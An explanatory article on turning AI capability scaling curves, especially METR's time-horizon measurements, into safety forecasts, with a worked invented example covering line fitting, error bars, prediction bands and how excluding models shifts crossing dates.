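# Reporting AI capability scaling results so that safety forecasts can be trusted

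## From a scaling curve to a safety forecast

A scaling curve plots AI models' performance against how much went into making them, or against when they appeared. The vertical axis shows a measure of performance, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. The horizontal axis shows the number of arithmetic operations used in training (compute), the number of adjustable values in the model (parameters), the amount of training text, or the date. A scaling law is an equation fitted to such a curve. AI developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs. Before spending heavily on one, a company can train several small models and estimate from them how the large one will perform.

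Developers, outside evaluators and governments also extend these curves to judge when a model may become able to do something dangerous, such as guide people with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon, or take over the work of an AI company's own researchers. People plan around the forecast date because safeguards against such abilities take time to build.

### Axes and power laws

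*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that model size and data size were the most common horizontal axes. The most common vertical axis is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the loss for a test text is the average over all its words. A word given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a word given a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is this average measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict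 a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the same quantity log-perplexity and proposes it as a basis for shared safety standards.

Loss tends to fall with scale in a regular way. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted 45 that described the trend with a power law, an equation of the form

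L = a · x^(−k)

where L is the loss, x is the scale, and a and k are numbers that the researcher estimates from the data. Suppose k is 0.05 and a small model has a loss of 4.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which brings it to 3.57. Another tenfold increase brings it to 3.18. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. On ordinary axes such a curve drops steeply and then runs almost flat, and a reader could easily conclude that progress had stopped. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

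log L = log a − k · log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −k. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it, a power law is therefore a straight line, and anyone can extend it with a ruler.

Real curves are often less obliging. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2022, which Li and colleagues set out as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

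with N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of training data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. E does not shrink: it is the error that would remain with unlimited data and compute, since nobody can predict every next word. Near that floor the line on logarithmic axes bends and levels off, and a forecaster who had ruled a straight line through the earlier points would expect more improvement than the equation allows.

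When the horizontal axis is a date, usually only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. A power law also appears as a straight line, but only when both axes are logarithmic.

### Three kinds of curve

The best-controlled curves plot loss against computing power. Researchers choose a set of model sizes in advance, spanning several orders of magnitude, and train each model with a similar recipe. Because they chose the scale themselves, they have good reason to attribute differences in loss to it. The papers that Li and colleagues surveyed fitted each scaling law to between four and several hundred data points, usually fewer than 50.

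Researchers can run the same experiment with test scores on the vertical axis. Scores are closer to what a safety forecaster wants, since no one can tell from a loss of 3.2 alone whether a model can write working attack code. But they are harder to extrapolate, because a score that runs from 0 to 100% cannot follow a straight line indefinitely.

Curves of capability against release date do not come from experiments. Each point is a product that a company decided to release, built with the compute, data, algorithms and post-training methods it had at the time. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists the scores by date, such as 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Plots of loss against release date are not experiments either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration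 in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models by release date. OpenAI had published the loss figures without the compute behind each model, and when Raschka saw OpenAI's chart, he said he would still love the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

These curves can support different conclusions about the same models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,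 almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, where the loss curve would not show it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that the reinforcement learning that follows does not affect the loss.

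The date curve includes those gains, but it also includes every other source of progress, so it can't show how much each contributed. If capability and spending on compute have both risen steadily for three years, we can't tell from the plot alone what would happen to capability if the spending stopped.

A compute curve does not give a forecaster a date. Suppose the fitted line reaches the dangerous level at 100 times today's compute. A developer would get there in 3.3 years if the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and in 4.2 years if it grows threefold. The date therefore depends on two extrapolations, one of capability and one of compute growth, and a better experiment improves only the first. This is probably part of why so many public forecasts use the date axis directly, despite its faults.

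### From eight points to a date

Turning a scaling curve into a forecast is simple enough to do by hand. A forecaster tests several models, selects the results to plot, and fits an equation to them. The forecaster then extends the fitted curve to a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The date when the curve reaches that threshold is called the crossing date.

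The data below are invented so that readers can check every step, and every later change to the analysis, with a calculator. An imaginary company releases eight models, one every six months. Its measure of capability, y, is the base-2 logarithm of a task length in minutes, so an increase of 1 in y means that the task length has doubled. The task length is patterned on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

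| Release (years) | Capability y | Task length | y on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 minutes | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5 minutes | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 6 minutes | 2.99 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 17 minutes | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 23 minutes | 5.12 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 79 minutes | 6.18 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 2 hours | 7.25 |
| 3.5 | 8.9 | 8 hours | 8.31 |

The company has set its threshold at y = 12, which is 4,096 minutes, or about 68 hours of human work.

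The usual way to fit a straight line to scattered points is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

1. Average the release times and the capabilities. The means are 1.75 years and 4.5875.
2. For each model, take the distance of its release time from 1.75, square it, and add up the eight squares. The total is 10.5.
3. For each model, multiply that same distance (negative for early models, positive for late ones) by the distance of its capability from 4.5875. These eight products add up to 22.325.
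4. Divide the second total by the first. The slope is 22.325 / 10.5 = 2.13 a year.
5. The line must pass through the two means, so its height at year 0 is 4.5875 − 2.126 × 1.75 = 0.87.

The fitted equation is y = 0.87 + 2.13t, where t is the time in years. A slope of 2.13 doublings a year means that task length doubles about every 5.6 months. Setting y to 12 gives the crossing date, t = (12 − 0.867) / 2.126 = 5.24. The newest model came out at year 3.5, so the lead time, the interval between the newest data point and the crossing date, is 1.74 years.

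Reading the line at year 2.25 would be interpolation, because that date falls between two models the company has tested, and their results would show if the line were badly wrong there. The forecast instead reads the line at year 5.24, which is extrapolation, with no later measurement to check it against. It extends past the data by half the length of the record and assumes that whatever produced the steady rise will continue to do so.

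Even for controlled experiments, Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate. Most of the 51 papers they surveyed covered only models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and 13 included models with more than 2 billion. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion.

### What depends on the date

Partly to meet legal duties, several large developers publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google defines them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. It also runs "early warning evaluations" and sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that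 a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

Setting an alert threshold requires a forecast of how much models will improve before the next assessment. Google may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. If the invented company assessed its models every six months, its line would predict a rise of 1.06 in y between assessments, and an alert at y = 10.9 (about 33 hours) would be just low enough. If progress were twice as fast, the alert would have to be near 9.9 (16 hours).

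In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a trend can itself be the threshold. One of the two ways Anthropic can cross its line for automated AI research is by observing or expecting two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if automation of the research is plausibly a substantial cause. For the invented company, the slope would have to rise from 2.13 to 4.25, so the trigger would depend directly on how well the company had estimated its slope. If Anthropic crosses the line and then publishes a risk report with significant redactions, it must obtain an outside review.

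Anthropic has also found it hard to deliver a forecast it had committed to. An earlier version of its policy called for a buffer of sixfold scaling between the level at which a test triggers a warning and the level that is actually dangerous. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

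A forecast can be too early or too late. If a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold earlier than forecast, a company may release it, or leave it exposed to theft, before protections are ready. The company can also pause work on the model. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. If a model got ahead of its safeguards, the company would put deployment or development on hold or add protocols, such as more precise tests. This plan works only if the tests show that the model is ahead of its safeguards. A company that trusts a forecast that is too late has less reason to test often, so the error that delays the safeguards can also delay the discovery that they are late.

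If a model crosses the threshold later than forecast, the company will have held back useful products, or spent money and staff on protections that nobody yet needed. Anthropic argues that pausing can also reduce safety. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses some of its ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for a company that sells models, and it is weak if all the leading developers slow down together. Still, it means that an early forecast is not always the cautious one. For the worst harms, forecasting too early is the safer error, because a company can lift a needless pause the following month but cannot call back a stolen model.

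Suppose the invented company needs 18 months to build its safeguards and starts at year 3.5. It will finish at year 5.0, about three months before the forecast crossing. If its models reach the threshold at year 4.5, then for six months it must either hold them back or run them without adequate protection. If they reach it at year 7, the safeguards will be ready two years early, and the company will have had no need to postpone any releases because of the forecast. Both dates are within two years of the forecast crossing, which the calculation gave to two decimal places.

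## Error bars on capability measurements, and what they leave out

The forecaster treated each of the invented company's eight capabilities as an exact number when placing the crossing at year 5.24. Real points on a scaling curve are estimates, because a developer tests a model on a limited set of tasks. Another set, or another run of the same set, would have put the point somewhere else. Error bars show how far the point might move for those reasons. They usually don't account for a badly timed task, a poor choice of equation, or a test that has little to do with real work.

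### One test score

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it comes to √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors each way, from 61% to 79%. Halving its width would take 400 questions, because n sits under a square root.

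Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, explained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to apply this formula to AI tests and where it goes wrong. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably miss all of them, so a hundred such questions carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones. If each group has m questions and the answers within it have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 passages with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, which raises the standard error to 7.9 points and widens the interval to 54–86%. On some popular tests, Miller found the corrected standard error was more than three times the naive one.

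A language model's output is also partly random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time on half of the 100 questions and 50% of the time on the other half. A single run has a standard error of 4.6 points. Averaging ten runs of every question reduces it to 2.4, but more runs can't reduce it below 2.0, because the 100 questions were themselves sampled at random. An evaluator who counts the ten runs as 1,000 separate questions gets 1.4 points, which is too small.

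The 1.96 rule works only when n is fairly large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the rule, for smaller tests. Tests of dangerous abilities are often smaller than that because each task is expensive to build. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of attack skills, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail every time. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every success rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval from almost 0 to 16%. A 16% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

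Even the naive formula would improve on common practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Forecasters who build scaling curves from published scores will often have to calculate the error bars themselves or do without them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

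METR does publish intervals for its time horizon, the measure that the invented company's capability scale is modeled on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure as a way to express AI ability in a unit people already understand.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It recruits software engineers to make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid set of times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass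 or a fail.

METR next fits a curve of success rate against task length, separately for each model. METR (2026) set out the equation in a March post by its researcher Alexander Barry. In a slightly rearranged form it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. This is a logistic curve, a falling S-shape when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated h at about 12 hours, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. The fitted success rate is then 98% for a one-minute task, 82% for an hour, 56% for eight hours and 37% for thirty. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 that comes to about 70 minutes, so a model with a 12-hour time horizon is reliable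 only on much shorter work.

METR calculates an interval using a bootstrap, which estimates how much the horizon could vary with the choice of tasks. The suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Because METR draws whole families, the method handles Miller's problem of related questions.

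### When a model outgrows its test

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, roughly the pace METR had measured, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

The interval became so wide because the suite had almost no tasks left that were hard for Opus 4.6. Of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. To locate a 50% point, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and this suite had very few on the harder side. When a bootstrap sample leaves out several of the tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to pull the curve down, so the estimated 50% point moves to much longer tasks. METR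 had no task longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval from 30 to 66 hours is extrapolation.

A few tasks can also shift the central estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from a set called RE-Bench. When METR dropped the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were gone. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of work. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

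METR had already tried to prevent this problem by adding longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people 8 hours or less. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had pointed out that the interval for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that took 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. But only five of those 31 tasks had measured human times, and within weeks Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the larger suite could measure.

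The larger overhaul came on November 20, 2026, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Time horizons have continued to double, about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR's update includes much longer tasks, which reduce the uncertainty caused by a shortage of hard tasks and let METR tell strong models apart again. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will sit a timed test that lasts a week, so METR's results now depend more on uncertain estimates.

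### Errors in the human times

METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but treats each task's human time as exact. In the March post, METR estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and researchers' guesses with the times people later took. About 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the guesses came within a factor of 4.

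Errors that large also bias the result. The most extreme entries in a noisy list tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks METR records as the longest are disproportionately ones whose length it has overestimated. A model near the top of the suite then gets credit for longer work than it did. When METR capped every task at 8 hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

METR also tried SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. The result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% lower. METR warns against taking this figure too seriously and could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. The correction is also an extrapolation, because nobody has noise-free data.

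ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If three engineers give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, METR records it as a two-hour task, although most engineers would need longer. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. It is unclear which correction should take precedence.

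ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The intervals widened by only 14%, because random errors largely cancel out across many tasks. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if METR's engineers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as one engineer typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

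The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Since it first published the trend, METR has argued on this basis that growth is so steep that even a tenfold error in the horizons would change an arrival date by only about two years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the original paper's seven-month doubling time and 12 months at the current 3.6 months. A 12-month error is still large for a developer who needs 18 months to build safeguards.

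The argument fails if the size of the error depends on task difficulty. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look too short, and METR would have underestimated how fast horizons were growing. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data. The exaggerated times of the longest tasks would instead make METR overestimate the growth. METR found that noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, so removing it would lower only the newest points and flatten the recent trend.

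### The assumed curve

An experiment in the March post shows how much the equation matters. METR altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the fit steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

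METR then fitted the same data with about ten other methods. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others assumed no particular equation. The results for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and most of the other methods gave a lower 50% horizon. METR had also recently corrected a fitting mistake that made every curve too shallow, which had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

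METR answers critics of its modelling by saying that reasonable choices generally stay within the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks, which those intervals do cover, is a larger source of uncertainty. This seems right, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours is so wide that a modelling choice can change the estimate a lot and still stay inside it. The corrections also tend to move estimates for the strongest models in the same direction, which an interval centred on 12 hours doesn't show.

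Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, went further in October 2026 and offered what they consider better estimates. They reanalysed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data by fitting a single spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, to all the models together. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

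To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and their two spline models beat METR's type of curve on all 12. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so those intervals omitted a source of uncertainty that mattered. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

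They also found that repeated attempts were less informative than METR's basic equation implies. If attempts were independent, a model would either pass or fail all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, as in Miller's correction.

METR had considered using splines. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) agreed that a spline would fit better, but explained that it had wanted a method people could easily understand and that the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought. In March it tried a separate spline for each model and saw no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this failed because the models did not share one curve.

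The leading models are now well past the flat stretch, but it still matters for forecasts because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly between a week and a month of human work, horizons could jump across that range in one release, and if it rises steeply they could stall. The invented company's threshold, 68 hours, lies in this unknown region. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the objection to all existing measures of AI capability. Lewis argues that on none of them does a step of one unit always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. A straight line on one scale may then bend on another, and the data can't show which scale is the true one.

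Anyone who draws a trend through the horizons must also choose which kind of trend to fit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four different trends to METR's results. They described the existing data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. An interval calculated under any one trend assumes that trend is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which trend to use. Better measurement of past models would not help much, because the four trends differ mostly where there are no models yet.

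### Test conditions and real work

The error bars also leave out uncertainty about elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. METR's bootstrap resamples attempts that the model made under one set of conditions, so it can't show whether better tools would have doubled the length of task the model could finish. This matters for safety forecasts because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and a determined user may later find the better tools. Cotra notes that AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though not perfectly. Those projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra guessed that on such work the agents' horizon already exceeded a hundred hours, when the best measured horizon was 12 hours.

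Most critics think the measure instead overstates what AI can do, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A program can grade them, and AI companies train their models heavily on work of that kind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

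Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. Naam's source inferred the horizons on METR's side of the ratio from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR had not measured them. Employees may also give a model tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. A large part of the gap is probably still real, because the modelling choices in METR's March post moved 80% horizons by a factor of only about 2, far less than 33, and OpenAI has said that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

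METR has responded to this kind of criticism by repeating its analysis on other benchmarks, where it found broadly similar exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian recount one exception, video understanding, where human time poorly predicted what AI models find difficult. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that the agreement between benchmarks may only reflect shared errors, because many of the others also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. This criticism is fair about the realism of the tasks but less convincing about the pace of growth, since guessed times could produce exponential growth by themselves only if they became steadily more wrong as models improved.

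The November update responds more directly by including tasks that require judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, after rating every model clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving, so a forecaster who cares about automated AI research has a precise trend for verifiable tasks but only a few observations of judgment.

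Unlike critics who think the chart overstates AI ability, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably understates progress toward human-level ability by requiring the same success rate at every task length.

### Confidence bands and prediction bands

The invented company's forecast also needs error bars, and readers often confuse two kinds. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a quantity such as the slope, or the height of the fitted line at a given date. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next observation. It is wider because individual models would scatter around the line even if the line were known exactly.

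The residuals are the distances between the eight capabilities and the fitted line, and their squares add up to 1.26. Dividing by 6 (eight points minus the two numbers the fit estimated) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of s = 0.459. The slope's standard error is 0.459 / √10.5 = 0.142. With so few points, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.447 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.78 to 2.47 doublings a year. This corresponds to a doubling time of 4.9 to 6.7 months.

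At any date t, the two ranges extend above and below the line by

confidence: 2.447 × s × √(1/8 + (t − 1.75)² / 10.5)

prediction: 2.447 × s × √(1 + 1/8 + (t − 1.75)² / 10.5)

The only difference is the 1 under the second root, which stands for the scatter of a single new model. The term with t grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data, so both bands widen. At year 5.24, where the line reaches 12, the confidence range is 10.7 to 13.3 and the prediction range is 10.3 to 13.7.

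To turn these into dates, find where the upper edge of each band reaches 12, and then where the lower edge does.

| Band (95%) | Upper edge reaches y = 12 | Lower edge reaches y = 12 | Lead time from year 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | year 4.72 | year 5.94 | 1.22 to 2.44 years |
| Prediction | year 4.52 | year 6.14 | 1.02 to 2.64 years |

The prediction band is the relevant one for safeguards because the danger comes from a particular model, not the average of the trend. A model at the threshold before year 4.52 would be surprising, as would one still below it after year 6.14. The band therefore turns the single forecast of year 5.24 into a range of about 19 months.

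The company's safeguards take 18 months to build and will be ready at year 5.0, three months before the single crossing date. But under the same assumptions, a model released at year 5.0 has about a one in four chance of already being over the threshold.

Even this range is narrow compared with the errors that METR's critics have found. It assumes that the straight line continues and that the scatter around it includes every error that matters. But an error common to all eight models produces no scatter. If every task length were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the line would move up or down by 1.2 doublings, and the central crossing date would shift to year 4.67 or 5.80. Naam's factor of 33 would delay it by 2.4 years, to year 7.6, far outside the range.

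A poor measurement of the newest model can also distort the forecast. If the company's last model had an interval as lopsided as that of Opus 4.6, its true capability could be anywhere from 7.7 to 11.4, against a measured 8.9. Refitting the line with the lower value puts the crossing at year 5.67, and with the higher value at year 4.55, so an error in that one model's measurement, where the test is weakest, can move the forecast by more than a year.

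## Models, tasks and checkpoints left off the curve

The invented company could also leave its newest model out of the fit. The company's test has few tasks of eight hours or more, so an analyst might reasonably judge the measurement too unreliable to use. Fitting the other seven models gives a slope of 1.96 doublings a year and a crossing date of 5.60. A second analyst might keep the newest model and drop the two oldest, because the company trained them with methods it has since abandoned. The slope is then 2.38 and the crossing date 4.96.

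The two dates are almost eight months apart. If a company's safeguards will be ready at year 5.0, they will be seven months early on the first analyst's forecast and two weeks late on the second's. Both dates fall inside the confidence range of 4.72 to 5.94 calculated from all eight models, so a reader who saw only one of the lines would have no reason to suspect it. An analyst who wants a late date, or an early one, can fit the line both ways, pick the preferred result, and then write down a reason for it. Clinical trials have a similar problem when researchers change the outcome they report after seeing the data.

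A table of exclusions makes this much harder to hide:

| Models left out | Reason | Measured y | Slope | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.13 | 5.24 |
| Years 0 and 0.5 | Abandoned training methods | 1.0 and 2.4 | 2.38 | 4.96 |
| Year 3.5 | Too few hard tasks in the test | 8.9 | 1.96 | 5.60 |
| All three | Both reasons | | 2.16 | 5.30 |

An analyst who accepted both reasons would get 5.30, within a month of the original forecast. The gap appears only when each analyst applies one reason and ignores the other. The table also gives the excluded results. The seven-model line predicts 7.9 for the newest model, which scored 8.9, which corresponds to a task length twice as long as predicted. The first analyst therefore removed the result furthest from the line.

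### Models that nobody tested or reported

METR warns readers not to treat the measurements on its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR gives priority to those that feed into a risk assessment. According to Nguyen and Fithian, updates to the time-horizon plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos.

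Leaving models, tasks or checkpoints off the curve does little harm if the evaluator chose what to test without knowing the results. Leaving out the newest and strongest models is more harmful, because the end of the curve is then based on weaker models and the forecast tends to predict that capabilities will arrive later than they do.

A rule about measurement quality can have this effect by accident. According to METR's page, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, follows METR's fitting rule and omits every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. It then extends the line to tasks of 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Suppose two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and the test puts one at 12 and the other at 21. The rule keeps the 12 and discards the 21, so the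 remaining points near the ceiling are too low on average and the fitted line is too flat. The paper calculates its uncertainty bands by resampling the remaining models, which can't correct for those the rule removed. It would be better to keep such a model in the analysis as "at least 16 hours" and fit the line with standard statistical methods for censored data.

Many date curves deliberately show only models that set a record on release. METR's older set of estimates covered 33 models, 17 of which it classed as state of the art. When it moved to a new task suite in January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. Some of the rest were no longer available or needed extensive changes to run. Others had been far from the frontier when they were released, so METR thought they were unlikely to change the trend. Leaving out weak models is sensible for a safety forecast,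 because the first model to cross a threshold will probably be one that sets a record.

A chart that shows only record-setting models favours lucky measurements as well as better models. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models one after another, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. The chart would show a rising trend even though nothing had improved. The first model is certain to set a record, the second has a one in two chance, the third one in three, and so on, so the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.9. The last record will on average be about 0.6 doublings above the true ability, because the highest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard deviations.

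When progress is as fast as the invented company's, fewer of the records are due to luck. If every record were 0.3 doublings too high, the slope would stay the same and the crossing date would be about seven weeks too early. The slope becomes too steep when the exaggeration grows over time, for instance because more companies are competing or the newest models have the widest error bars, as they did in METR's results in early 2026. An evaluator can guard against this by plotting every measured model in grey behind the records.

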